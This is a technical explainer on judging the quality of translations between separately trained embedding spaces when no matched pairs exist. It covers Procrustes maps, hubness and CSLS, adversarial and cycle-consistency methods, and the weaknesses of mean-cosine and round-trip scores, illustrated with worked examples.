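# Checking the quality of an embedding translation without ground-truth pairs

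## Choosing a translation between two embedding spaces when no matched pairs exist

An embedding is a vector (a list of numbers) that a machine-learning model uses to represent an item such as a word, sentence or image. Training places the vectors of similar items near each other, and much search, recommendation and language software works by comparing these vectors. Two models trained separately place the same items in different coordinate systems, so we can't meaningfully compare a vector from one with a vector from the other without first translating between them.

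A translator is a function that takes vectors from a source space to a target space. Engineers can fit one easily if they have ground-truth pairs, each a source vector and a target vector known to represent the same item. Since about 2017, researchers have also learned translators from two unmatched sets of vectors, between the vocabularies of human languages, between models that embed whole texts and, more roughly, between images and captions. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a security risk in which someone obtains a database of vectors, without the texts behind them or the model that made them, and recovers part of the content by translating the vectors into the space of a known model. *A Call for More Rigor in Unsupervised Cross-lingual Learning* (Artetxe, Ruder and colleagues, 2020) mentions unknown and even non-human languages,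 for which nobody could supply a dictionary. In such cases nobody can look up whether a translation is right, so engineers have to rely on internal scores, which are computed from the translator and the two sets of vectors alone.

### Why separate training gives incompatible coordinates

The usual measure of closeness between embeddings is cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. By default, a vector's nearest neighbour is the vector with the highest cosine similarity to it.

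*When Embedding Models Meet* (Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) traces the incompatibility to the training objective. The losses that embedding models minimise usually depend only on distances or dot products between vectors. Rotating or reflecting the whole space changes none of these, so the loss stays the same, and which of the equivalent orientations a model ends up with depends on chance in the training run.

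Suppose model A embeds words in two dimensions, with *cat* at (1, 0) and *dog* at (0.8, 0.6). Model B has the same geometry rotated by 90 degrees, with *cat* at (0, 1) and *dog* at (−0.6, 0.8). Within each model, the cosine between *cat* and *dog* is 0.8. Across the models, the cosine between the two vectors for *dog* is 0, while the cosine between A's *dog* and B's *cat* is 0.6, so a program that matched raw vectors would translate *dog* as *cat*.

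The embedding spaces of real models differ by more than a rotation. The models have different architectures and training data, and sometimes different numbers of dimensions. Two languages also rarely divide up meanings in the same way. Translation without pairs depends on the spaces sharing enough internal geometry despite these differences. In 2024, Huh and colleagues conjectured that models converge on a common representation as they grow, which they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Jha and colleagues build on it with the stronger claim that this common structure is enough to learn a translator without pairs.

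### Fitting a translator to known pairs

With pairs in hand the problem has an exact solution. Put the source vectors in the columns of a matrix X and their counterparts, in the same order, in the columns of Y. The orthogonal Procrustes problem asks for the rotation or reflection W that brings WX closest to Y:

minimise ‖WX − Y‖² over all W with WᵀW = I

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Schönemann (1966), in *A generalized solution of the orthogonal procrustes problem*, gave the procedure that researchers still use. Because an orthogonal W preserves lengths, only one term of the expanded square depends on W, and the task becomes maximising the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of WXYᵀ. The singular value decomposition factors YXᵀ into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with no negative entries. The trace then equals that of (UᵀWV)Σ. Since UᵀWV is orthogonal,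 none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, so the trace is greatest when UᵀWV is the identity, which gives W = UVᵀ. In the cat-and-dog example, this calculation recovers the quarter turn exactly.

An orthogonal map preserves every distance and cosine within the source space, so it cannot distort the space to fit a few bad pairs. An unrestricted linear map would fit the known pairs at least as closely, but without this protection. Smith, Turban and colleagues (2017), in *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax*, found that this robustness makes a map fitted to a poor dictionary nearly as accurate as one fitted to a good dictionary. They translated English words into Italian with 43% accuracy after fitting to an expert dictionary, and with 40% after fitting only to strings spelled identically in both languages.

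Maystre and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the best rotation between two spaces, the Procrustes map. If corresponding dot products in the two spaces differ by at most δ (as a root mean square), this map leaves an average squared distance of at most √(2D)·δ between counterparts, where D is the number of dimensions. For vectors of length 1 and D = 768, a common size, the bound at δ = 0.01 guarantees an average squared distance below 0.4, which means an average cosine above 0.8. At δ = 0.1 it guarantees practically nothing. The bound covers the worst case for a map fitted with matched pairs, and it does not provide a way to find that map without them.

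### Accuracy, rank and hubs

Researchers who develop unpaired methods test them on spaces for which they do have pairs, and they keep those pairs out of training. For each source item, they rank the candidate target vectors by closeness to the translation. Top-1 accuracy, which word-translation papers call precision at 1, is the share of items whose true counterpart ranks first. Mean rank is the average position of the true counterpart. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing among n candidates gives about n/2.

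Top-1 accuracy and mean rank can disagree. When Jha and colleagues translated from the text-embedding model GTE to another called E5, top-1 accuracy was 0.99, but mean rank was 5.19 among 8,192 candidates. For the mean to be that high, the true counterparts of the few missed items must have ranked hundreds of places down on average.

The average cosine between a translation and its true counterpart can be a misleading measure of quality. Jha and colleagues compared their own method, vec2vec, with optimal transport, a family of algorithms that match two sets of points with the least total mismatch. On translation from the model Granite to GTE, optimal transport reached a mean cosine of 0.85 but a top-1 accuracy of zero, while vec2vec reached 0.87 and an accuracy of 0.95. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, suggests a likely reason. All the vectors of a text-embedding model share a large common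 component, with the mean vector accounting for roughly 30 to 70% of each vector's length, so even unrelated texts have high cosines. Dar subtracts the mean before translating, and on one pair of models gets a mean cosine of only 0.49 with a top-1 accuracy of 0.98. A user can therefore conclude very little from a mean cosine without knowing how close the translations are to the wrong candidates.

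A further weakness of nearest-neighbour search in spaces with many dimensions is that some vectors, called hubs, are near neighbours of an unusually large number of others, whether or not they are related in meaning. In *Improving zero-shot learning by mitigating the hubness problem*, Dinu, Lazaridou and Baroni (2014) took 1,500 English test words and counted how often each vector in an Italian vocabulary of 200,000 appeared among the 20 nearest neighbours of the test items. Translation made the problem worse. No word appeared in more than 11 lists when they searched with the true Italian vectors, but the worst hubs appeared in 40 or more when they searched with vectors translated from English. In one example, the nearest neighbour of the translated *backwardness* was not the correct *arretratezza* but the string "11/09/2002", which appeared in the neighbour lists of 110 English words.

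Newer models also have hubs. *GICDM* (2026) examines several current image-embedding models and finds hubs in all of them. In the mildest case, the 1% of points that appear most often among other points' five nearest neighbours do so more than four times as often as the average point, and 10% of points never appear.

Being a nearest neighbour is a one-way relation, and hubs exploit the asymmetry: a hub may be nearest to a hundred translated words, but only one of those can be nearest to it. One defence is to accept only mutual nearest neighbours, a translated source vector and a target vector that are each other's nearest. Another is to change the measure of closeness. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, introduced cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS:

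CSLS(Wx, y) = 2 cos(Wx, y) − r_T(Wx) − r_S(y)

The term r_T(Wx) is the mean cosine between the translated vector Wx and its K nearest target vectors. The term r_S(y) is the mean cosine between the target vector y and its K nearest translated source vectors. A hub is close to many translated words, so its large r_S lowers its score more.

This invented example uses three English words, their three Italian counterparts and K = 2. Each cell gives the cosine followed by the CSLS value.

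| | *fiume* (river) | *pane* (bread) | *luna* (moon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | 0.60 / 0.125 | 0.65 / −0.025 | 0.30 / −0.475 |
| bread | 0.25 / −0.450 | 0.75 / 0.300 | 0.20 / −0.550 |
| moon | 0.30 / −0.475 | 0.65 / −0.025 | 0.60 / 0.125 |

By plain cosine, *pane* is the nearest neighbour of all three English words, so two of the three translations are wrong. For CSLS, the two highest cosines in the *pane* column are 0.75 and 0.65, so r_S(*pane*) = 0.70. For *fiume* they are 0.60 and 0.30, so r_S(*fiume*) = 0.45. The two highest in the *river* row are 0.65 and 0.60, so r_T(river) = 0.625. The score of *river* with *pane* is then 2 × 0.65 − 0.625 − 0.70 = −0.025, and with *fiume* it is 2 × 0.60 − 0.625 − 0.45 = 0.125. CSLS therefore correctly picks *fiume*, and it gets the other two words right.

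For a given English word, r_T is the same for every candidate, so only r_S affects their ranking. r_T matters when searching for the source word nearest to a target word, so it also affects which pairs are mutual nearest neighbours. In the table, only *bread* and *pane* are mutual nearest neighbours under plain cosine, while all three correct pairs are under CSLS.

On real data, Conneau and colleagues kept the same Procrustes map from English to Esperanto and changed only the lookup method, which raised top-1 accuracy from 22.1% to 29.3%. They set K to 10 and found that 5 or 50 gave essentially the same results. This insensitivity to K is very useful here because the rival correction by Smith and colleagues has a parameter that needs tuning on held-out data, as *MINER* (2026) notes in a comparison of hub corrections for image search.

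### Learning a translator without pairs

Conneau and colleagues released their method under the name MUSE. It begins with a discriminator, a small neural network that estimates the probability that a given vector is a translated source vector rather than a genuine target vector. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to make its estimates more accurate and updating W to make them less accurate. An extra step keeps W close to orthogonal. If training succeeds, the translated vectors are distributed so much like the target vectors that the discriminator can no longer distinguish them.

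Two clouds can overlap without their points being correctly matched, so the map at this stage is only approximate. MUSE refines it by collecting pairs of mutual nearest neighbours under CSLS among the most frequent words, treating them as known pairs, and solving the Procrustes problem on them. The new W gives a better list of pairs, and the step can be repeated, though Conneau and colleagues saw little gain after the first round.

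Adversarial training alone translated English words into Spanish with a top-1 accuracy of 69.8% using plain cosine similarity and 75.7% using CSLS, on 1,500 test words with 200,000 candidates. Refinement raised the CSLS figure to 81.7%, slightly above the 81.4% of a Procrustes map fitted to a 5,000-word dictionary. From English to Chinese, the unpaired method reached 32.5%, compared with 42.7% for the map fitted to a dictionary.

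Words come from a limited vocabulary, so most English words have a counterpart in the Italian list, but a whole text usually has no counterpart in another collection. Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on two sets of a million short passages with no passage in common, so no source vector had a true partner in the target data. Each space has an input adapter, a small network that maps its vectors into a shared latent space, and an output adapter that maps them back out, with a common network between the two. To translate a vector, vec2vec passes it through the source space's input adapter, the common network and the target space's output adapter. Discriminators work on both the translated and the latent vectors. Further loss terms penalise changes to a vector when it passes through the latent space and back to its own space, changes when it makes a round trip through the other model's space,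 and changes in the dot products among a batch of vectors.

Across the 20 directions between five text-only models, top-1 accuracy ranged from 0.82 to 1.00. The same method failed on some directions involving CLIP, a model trained partly on images. From GTE to CLIP, accuracy was 0.00 and the mean rank was 3,233 out of 8,192. Jha and colleagues could compute these scores because they had the matched pairs. A user with only the two sets of vectors could not, and would not know after training whether either translator worked.

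Later methods drop adversarial training. Dar groups the vectors of each space into clusters, matches the cluster centres by comparing their similarities to one another, uses those matches to form provisional pairs, and then alternates between Procrustes and rematching. This performs as well as or better than vec2vec on nearly every pair of models, and takes under ten minutes on an ordinary CPU, while vec2vec takes one to seven days on a GPU. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar procedure to images and captions. The resulting alignment is coarse. On a standard captioning dataset, the true match was on average about 15% of the way down the ranking, compared with 50% for chance and 0.06% for CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs.

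### Selection and certification

All these methods involve choices that the training data do not determine. One is when to stop an adversarial run. Another is how to set the hyperparameters, the quantities such as learning rates and loss weights that stay fixed during training. Conneau and colleagues found that the best values vary a good deal between language pairs. When Jha and colleagues left out hyperparameter tuning, the top-1 accuracy of their translator from GTE to the model GTR fell from 0.91 to 0.00. Results also depend on the seed, the random starting point of a run. Adversarial training is unstable enough that some seeds fail, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several.

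A developer without matched pairs can't set a few hundred aside to test which translation is best, so they have to choose using an internal score. Conneau and colleagues used a score based on the similarity between translated words and their nearest targets to decide when to stop training and to set hyperparameters. Choosing this way can work almost as well as choosing with pairs. In *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* (2017), which deals with full sentences, models chosen by an internal score sometimes scored 1 or 2 points lower on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, than models chosen with 500 translated sentences.

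Schnaus and colleagues avoid the choice by using the same settings for every experiment. This moves the problem to an earlier stage, because someone had to learn that those settings work. Artetxe and colleagues likewise observe that developing an internal score and showing that it tracks accuracy requires parallel data. They consider development without any cross-lingual signal "unrealistic" and advise researchers to develop on one language pair and evaluate on others.

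Selection, the only use of the score so far, means picking the best of several candidate translators. Certification means concluding from the score that a particular translator is accurate enough to rely on. A score can be good enough for one use but not the other. Suppose five seeds produce translators that are right 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4% of the time. A score that ranks them perfectly will select the best one, but that translator is still wrong 96% of the time. Conversely, a score might reliably separate translators above 80% accuracy from those below 10% and still rank an 85% translator above a 90% one.

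Selection and certification require different evidence. A score can be trusted for selection if it rises and falls with accuracy among candidates for the same two spaces. For certification, a given score has to imply roughly the same accuracy on other spaces, including ones where nobody has checked the accuracy. The cosines above give reason to doubt that cosine meets this second requirement, since 0.85 went with an accuracy of zero in one set-up and 0.49 with near-perfect accuracy in another.

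Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, search for a rotation that maximizes an objective measuring how close the points of one space come to the points of another. They run the search from 50 starting points and keep the rotation with the highest objective value. To test this rotation, they use it to connect the front of one image classifier to the back of another. The joined network classifies 96.6% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 96.8% using a rotation fitted to known pairs. On CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, it classifies 31.2% correctly, compared with 34.5%. In their experiments, high objective values went with good alignments, and they conclude that "it is possible to verify whether an alignment is desirable" and to keep trying until one is.

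The experiments support keeping the restart with the highest objective score out of 50. Verifying an alignment between spaces without known pairs also requires a threshold score above which alignments are good. Narayanaswamy and colleagues report that the method often still needs known pairs to give useful results on word vectors and on CLIP. One of 50 restarts on such a space would still have the highest score, even if none produced a useful alignment.

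## Scoring a translation by its similarity to the nearest target vectors

If a translator works, each translated word should land close to some word of the target language. Conneau and colleagues measured how close the translations land on average, and used this score to decide when to stop training and to set hyperparameters. Several later word-translation projects adopted the score because it needs only the translator and the two sets of vectors. Its obvious weakness is that a translated word can land very close to a target word that means something else.

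### Computing the score

Conneau and colleagues start with the 10,000 most frequent source words. They translate each one with the current map W and look up the target word with the highest CSLS value, the hub-corrected similarity described earlier. They then average the plain cosine similarities between the translated vectors and the target vectors they found. For n source words,

score(W) = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(Wxᵢ, y_t(i))

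where t(i) is the target word that CSLS picks for source word i. CSLS decides which target word counts as the translation, but the quantity averaged is an ordinary cosine.

In the earlier example with *river*, *bread* and *moon*, CSLS picks the three correct Italian words, with cosines of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.60, so the average score is 0.65. A plain cosine lookup picks *pane* (bread) all three times, with cosines of 0.65, 0.75 and 0.65. Its score is higher, at 0.68, even though two of the three translations are wrong. No lookup can give a higher average than plain cosine on any data, because plain cosine always picks the word with the highest cosine. Adding words to the target vocabulary can raise the plain-cosine score but never lower it, because each translation then has more candidates. Two scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same lookup rule and the same vocabularies.

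The score covers only frequent words, so it is an average over the part of the vocabulary where the translator does best. Rare words have less reliable vectors, which makes them harder to align, and Conneau and colleagues report that accuracy on the most frequent pairs is already high after adversarial training.

The score also doesn't measure whether the chosen word is right. *Two Way Adversarial Unsupervised Word Translation* (Cole, 2019) lists the first eight errors of a French-to-English translator. The translator gave "sack" for *sac* where the dictionary has "bag", "zero" for *nullé* instead of "null", and "tensile" for *matériau* instead of "material". In all eight cases the dictionary's answer ranked between second and ninth. Each error lowers top-1 accuracy but not the score, which uses the cosine with whichever word is chosen.

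### The evidence behind it

Conneau and colleagues describe their score as highly correlated with translation accuracy. They support this with one plot and one statement, and give no correlation coefficient for either. The plot shows the score and word-translation accuracy at each epoch (a fixed stretch of training) of a single run, for which they turned off their usual rule of halving the learning rate whenever the score falls. The two curves move closely together, and selecting by the score gives the model from epoch 10. They also state that the score correlates better with accuracy on their evaluation tasks than do optimal-transport distances such as the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement that would turn one cloud of points into the other.

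They also tried choosing the moment when the discriminator's accuracy drops sharply, a criterion from an earlier adversarial method. It did not track translation accuracy in their experiments. It also works only within a single run, so a developer can't use it to compare hyperparameter settings. The mean cosine can be used both within a run and across settings.

Later papers relied on the correlation between average cosine and accuracy, though one run is narrow evidence for it. *Word Embedding Transformation for Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Lexicon Induction* (2021) trains each translator with three seeds and reports the one with the highest average cosine. *Robust Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Word Embedding using Domain Flow Interpolation* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2022) saves the model with the highest average cosine during training. Both papers cite Conneau and colleagues for the correlation.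 A test on fifteen languages, discussed later with the other evidence on accuracy, is much broader.

Cole had less success with the score as a stopping rule. After each epoch, Cole computed the mean similarity for the 10,000 most common source words. The best models appeared before the score began to fall, typically after two or three epochs, so waiting for a fall would have meant training for too long. Cole switched to a fixed schedule that cut the learning rate by 5% per epoch. The evidence is a brief remark in a small paper, without published curves, and the score may still work well in other set-ups.

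Tang and colleagues report a case more favourable to the score. They plot it during English-to-Japanese training for their own method and for the earlier adversarial method it builds on. The earlier method failed in all ten runs, and its score was very unstable. The new method reached a top-1 accuracy of 46.7%, and its score climbed smoothly. Someone without a dictionary would have had good reason to prefer the new method.

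When results vary widely between seeds, a score is useful even if it only separates failed runs from working ones. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2018), in *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings*, ran the public MUSE code ten times on a hard English–Italian dataset. Only three runs got above 5% accuracy. The best reached 45.4%, and the average over all ten was 13.6%. A score that only identified the three working runs would therefore give most of the possible benefit.

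At the same success rate, three independent seeds would all fail about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), and no selection score could help in those cases.

### Scoring both directions

In *Duality Regularization for Unsupervised Bilingual Lexicon Induction*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found in preliminary experiments that the one-direction score "does not always work well" for adversarial training. They train one map in each direction and average the forward and backward scores, usually with equal weights.

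Checking both directions is useful because a score for one map doesn't show whether the other works. In their results on a harder dataset, the adversarial method of Conneau and colleagues, run separately in each direction, reached 40.3% from English to German in its best run but scored 0.00% from German to English in all ten runs.

In *Unsupervised Word Translation Pairing using Refinement based Point Set Registration*, Oprea, Dutta and Assem (2020) score pairs in both spaces, using the 25,000 most frequent source words. They add the similarity between the translated source vector and the target vector to the similarity between the source vector and the back-translated target vector. They report that this sum tracks translation accuracy better than the one-direction score.

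How much the second direction adds depends on the backward map. If the forward map is an orthogonal matrix W and the backward map is its inverse, Wᵀ, then (Wx)·y = x·(Wᵀy). Neither map changes lengths, so a given pair has the same cosine in both spaces, and measuring it a second time adds no information. The average used by Bai and colleagues would still add information, because looking up a source word for each target word produces a different list of pairs. The two maps can give different similarities for the same pair only if one is not the inverse of the other, as can happen when a developer trains them separately.

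### Averaging over fewer pairs

Other variants discard doubtful pairs before averaging. Tang and colleagues keep a pair only if the target word is also among the 10,000 most frequent in its language. A stricter filter keeps only mutual nearest neighbours, as MUSE does when it refines a map. Conneau and colleagues report that this makes the list of pairs much shorter but more accurate.

Applying the same filter to the score can reverse the ranking of good and bad translations. In the *river*, *bread* and *moon* example, only *bread* and *pane* are mutual nearest neighbours under plain cosine, so the filtered average is 0.75. Under CSLS, all three correct pairs pass the filter, and the average is 0.65. The score falls even though the number of correct translations rises from one to three. A poor translator can likewise get a high filtered average from a few pairs that happen to be close.

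Anyone who reports a filtered average should therefore also report how many pairs it covers. Alternatively, they can count every discarded word as zero. In the example, this gives 0.25 for plain cosine and 0.65 for CSLS, which ranks them correctly. Tang and colleagues' frequency filter needs the same precaution, since the number of pairs that pass it also varies between translators.

Some source words have no counterpart in the target language. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) searches for these lexical gaps by computing the CSLS similarity between each source word and its nearest target word, with ten neighbours in the correction. It then compares the values for gap words with those for ordinary words.

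A low similarity can come from a bad translator or from a word with no counterpart in the target language. If many words lack counterparts, the average similarity may be low even with the best possible translator, so a threshold that works for one pair of languages may be wrong for another.

### A high score for a translator that ignores its input

Suppose the target vectors y₁, …, yₙ all have length 1, and let μ be their mean. Consider a translator that ignores its input and always returns the unit vector in the direction of the mean, u = μ/‖μ‖. Its cosine with target yᵢ is u·yᵢ, because both vectors have length 1. The average over all targets is

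(1/n) Σᵢ u·yᵢ = u·μ = (μ·μ)/‖μ‖ = ‖μ‖

With ‖μ‖ = 0.8, this translator has an average cosine of 0.8 with the targets. If each target is the true counterpart of one source item, the translator's average cosine with the true counterparts is also 0.8. No other constant output has a higher average, since u·μ is largest when u points along μ.

For comparison, the average cosine between two targets drawn at random is ‖μ‖², or 0.64. The constant translator therefore scores considerably higher than random guessing, although its output contains no information about the input.

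Every input leads to the same output, so every lookup returns the same target vector. With a plain cosine lookup, this is the target closest to u. Its cosine with u is at least the average of 0.8, so the internal score is at least 0.8. If the n words have distinct counterparts, at most one translation is correct, so the accuracy for 10,000 words is at most 0.01%.

The hub correction does not prevent this. Since all the translated vectors equal u, r_S(y), the mean cosine between a target y and its K nearest translated vectors, is cos(u, y). The CSLS value becomes 2 cos(u, y) − r_T(u) − cos(u, y) = cos(u, y) − r_T(u). Since r_T(u) is the same for every candidate, CSLS ranks the targets exactly as plain cosine does. A filter for mutual nearest neighbours leaves at most one pair once ties are broken, and that pair's cosine is also at least 0.8. The failure would be obvious from the number of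 surviving pairs but not from their average cosine.

An orthogonal map preserves distances, so it cannot collapse in this way, and the nearly orthogonal maps of MUSE avoid the extreme case. A milder version of the problem can still occur. Suppose both spaces have means of length 0.8, and W rotates one mean direction onto the other but matches nothing else correctly. The average cosine between a translated vector and a random target is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the average cosine to the nearest target is higher. A map that aligns only the means could therefore score 0.7.

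Translators such as vec2vec have no orthogonality constraint and rely on their other loss terms to prevent collapse. Dar points out that methods that can reshape the space have an advantage on cosine similarity over methods that leave the geometry unchanged.

This problem matters in practice for text embeddings. Dar estimates that the mean makes up 30 to 70% of a vector's length, which would put a constant translator's average cosine with the true counterparts at roughly 0.3 to 0.7. A user can find this level without matched pairs by calculating ‖μ‖ from the target vectors.

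Subtracting the mean from each space removes most of this advantage. VecMap, the method of Artetxe and colleagues, scales all vectors to length 1, subtracts the mean and scales them again. On English and Italian, the average cosine between true pairs is then 0.009 for a random map and 0.582 for the best map fitted to known pairs. VecMap's starting map, built without pairs, reaches 0.112. This is well above chance, but the resulting dictionary is only 0.52% accurate.

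Even after centring, the same cosine can correspond to different accuracy on different tasks. Bai and colleagues report that a Procrustes map fitted to known pairs translates 45.3% of test words correctly on the same English–Italian benchmark, where the best average cosine was 0.582. Dar's centred cosine was lower, at 0.49, but accuracy was near-perfect. Part of the difference arises because a vocabulary of 200,000 words contains many more close wrong answers than a set of 8,192 texts.

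### Refinement raises the score even when the pairs are wrong

The refinement step in most of these methods optimises almost the same quantity that the score measures. The simplest version uses unit vectors and plain nearest neighbours, and alternates between two steps.

1. With the list of pairs fixed, Procrustes finds the orthogonal W with the largest total cosine over those pairs. The total cannot fall, because the old W was one of the options.
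2. With W fixed, the method replaces each word's partner with its nearest target. The total cannot fall here either, because the old partner was one of the options.

With a plain lookup, the mean-cosine score is the total divided by the number of words, so it rises or stays level at every step, whether or not any of the pairs are correct. With CSLS or a filter for mutual neighbours, this guarantee is no longer exact, but refinement still moves the map towards pairs that the map itself produced. An increase in the score during refinement is therefore very weak evidence that the translation has improved.

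Artetxe and colleagues describe the same problem in VecMap, where they call the alternation self-learning. The procedure always converges to a local optimum, a solution that no single step can improve, and from a completely random start that optimum tends to be poor. To escape poor optima, VecMap randomly ignores most candidate pairs at first and considers more of them each time the objective stops improving.

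Self-learning that starts without known pairs can miss much better solutions. *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2020) reports that VecMap reached an accuracy of about 1% or less on seven of eight translation tasks. When the researchers instead started self-learning from a small dictionary of 74 to 154 known pairs, it reached accuracies of 18 to 58% on those seven tasks.

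The score can still help choose between solutions if bad ones end with visibly lower scores than good ones. *Non-Adversarial Unsupervised Word Translation* (2018) relies on this. It runs its method from many random starting points, 500 according to Dar, and compares the runs by reconstruction error, which is how closely a translated word from the other language reproduces each word vector. Training itself minimises a nearest-neighbour distance, so the selection criterion is close to the training objective.

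Comparing restarts by their objective values is ordinary practice in optimisation, and it finds the right translator as long as the best-scoring solution is also the correct one. To check this condition independently, a developer needs a measure that the training did not optimise.

Dar's results contain a small sign that similarity to the nearest target vectors can differ from similarity to the true counterparts. Dar's refinement reaches nearly identical cosines from different starting points. A further step that matches clusters instead of individual vectors then raises the cosine to the true counterparts by about 0.01 on most pairs of models. Dar suspects that the nearest-neighbour matching had introduced a systematic bias. The effect is slight here because the maps were already almost perfect.

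### Cosine to the true counterpart

In their evaluation tables, Jha and colleagues report the average cosine between each translation and the embedding of the same text in the target model, which allows a harder test of cosine as a measure. Computing this average requires matched pairs, so it is not an internal score, which has to use the nearest target vector instead of the true one. But if a high cosine with the true target does not imply a correct match, a high cosine with the nearest target is unlikely to imply one either.

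The table below gives some of their results. The general text consists of user queries and Wikipedia answers, the kind of data they trained vec2vec on. Stella and Qwen are two other text-embedding models.

| Translation | Method | Test data | Mean cosine to true counterpart | Top-1 accuracy | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTE | vec2vec | tweets | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.3 of 800 |
| Granite to GTE | vec2vec | medical records | 0.85 | 0.08 | 346 of 8,192 |
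| Stella to E5 | vec2vec | medical records | 0.85 | 0.51 | 26 of 8,192 |
| GTE to Stella | vec2vec | medical records | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.0 of 8,192 |
| GTR to GTE | optimal transport | general text | 0.85 | 0.00 | 3,071 of 8,192 |
| CLIP to Granite | vec2vec | general text | 0.74 | 0.72 | 4.5 of 8,192 |
| CLIP to GTE | vec2vec | general text | 0.75 | 0.00 | 2,679 of 8,192 |
| GTE to Qwen | vec2vec | general text | 0.50 | 0.92 | 2.3 of 1,024 |

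Rows with a mean cosine of 0.85 have accuracies of 0.00, 0.08, 0.51, 0.95 and 1.00. The two rows from Granite to GTE use the same translator and have the same cosine, but accuracy falls from 0.95 on tweets to 0.08 on medical records. The larger number of candidates explains little of this drop, because the same translator reaches 0.95 on general text with 8,192 candidates. More likely, the medical records are so similar that many wrong records are about as near to the translation as the right one. The translations still land in the right region, since the true record ranks in the top 5% on average.

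The optimal-transport row looks very much like the constant translator. Optimal transport spreads each source vector's weight over many targets, and Jha and colleagues measure the cosine from the weighted average of those targets. If the weights are nearly even, this average is close to the mean vector for every input.

The figures fit this explanation. The baseline has a cosine of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.00 when translating into GTR from any of the four other text models, so the cosine seems to depend on the target space, not the source. The explanation may be incomplete, since a mean of length 0.85 for GTE would be somewhat above Dar's rough range.

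The transport baseline also helps explain the two CLIP rows. vec2vec mostly works from CLIP to Granite, where its cosine of 0.74 is above the baseline's 0.69. It fails from CLIP to GTE, where its cosine of 0.75 is well below the baseline's 0.85. vec2vec's two cosines are almost equal because unrelated texts have higher cosines in GTE's space than in Granite's.

A cosine is more informative when compared with the cosine that an uninformative translator reaches, but this comparison can still miss a good translator. In translation from GTR to E5, vec2vec and the baseline both have a cosine of 0.83, but vec2vec's accuracy is 0.84 and the baseline's is 0.00.

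Cosine is more informative when the two spaces and the method stay the same. Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec to translate from GTE to GTR. With 10,000 GTE vectors, the mean cosine was 0.57 and accuracy was 0.01. With 50,000, they rose to 0.74 and 0.81. With 500,000, the cosine was 0.75 and accuracy was 0.92. The cosine clearly distinguishes the failed translator from the two working ones, but those two differ by 0.01 in cosine and 11 percentage points in accuracy.

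## Scoring a translation by going there and back

A translator that returns the same vector for every input can land very close to the nearest target vectors, but the inputs can't be recovered from its output. Another way to score a translator without matched pairs is therefore to translate each vector into the other space and back, then measure its distance from the original. Translating back requires a second translator. If F takes source vectors to the target space and G takes target vectors to the source space, cycle consistency means that G(F(x)) = x for every source vector x and F(G(y)) = y for every target vector y.

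### The cycle loss

Jha and colleagues train vec2vec partly by minimising the average squared distance between each vector and its round trip:

L(F, G) = E‖G(F(x)) − x‖² + E‖F(G(y)) − y‖²

Here E is the average over source vectors x in the source term and over target vectors y in the target term. The loss is zero only if F and G undo each other on all of these vectors.

A constant translator does badly on this loss because G always receives the same vector and so always returns the same output. The best such output is the mean source vector m, which leaves an average squared distance of 1 − ‖m‖² for vectors of length 1. If ‖m‖ = 0.8, the source term is 0.36, while a translator that keeps all the information can reach zero. With the constant translator, the average cosine between each vector and its round trip would still be 0.8, so a cosine version of the test works better after subtracting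 the mean.

This kind of collapse happens in practice. Mohiuddin and Joty (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Autoencoder for Unsupervised Word Translation*, describe an early adversarial word translator that mapped every word to a single vector. They added a cycle loss partly to prevent this.

If two different inputs have the same translation, translating back cannot recover both. A very low round-trip loss therefore shows that the translator keeps different inputs apart, but not that it translates any of them correctly.

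### Why wrong translations can come back perfectly

Suppose F multiplies a vector by an orthogonal matrix W, and G multiplies by its transpose Wᵀ. Then G(F(x)) = WᵀWx = x for every x, and F(G(y)) = WWᵀy = y for every y. The cycle loss is therefore zero for any orthogonal W, including one chosen at random, so it gives no information about the accuracy of this pair of maps.

The simplest orthogonal matrix is the identity, which leaves every vector as it is. Jha and colleagues used it as a baseline for translating between five text-embedding models that all have 768 dimensions. The round trip is therefore perfect in all 20 directions. Top-1 accuracy was 0.99 or 1.00 in the six directions between models built on the same earlier network, and 0.00 in the other 14.

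The problem is not limited to orthogonal maps. Take any F and G, and let P be any invertible map from the target space to itself, which we can think of as a relabelling of the targets. Define F′(x) = P(F(x)) and G′(y) = G(P⁻¹(y)). Then

G′(F′(x)) = G(P⁻¹(P(F(x)))) = G(F(x))

so the source term stays the same whatever P does. In the target term, the new round trip is P(F(G(P⁻¹(y)))). If F and G originally returned every target vector exactly, this equals P(P⁻¹(y)) = y, and a perfect loss stays perfect. If the original round trip was imperfect, the target term still keeps its value when P preserves distances and only swaps target vectors with one another. Other relabellings may change it.

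In this invented example, P shifts each of four Italian words to the next one.

| English word | Correct translation | Translation by F′ | Back-translation by G′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | *fiume* | *pane* (bread) | river |
| bread | *pane* | *luna* (moon) | bread |
| moon | *luna* | *sale* (salt) | moon |
| salt | *sale* | *fiume* (river) | salt |

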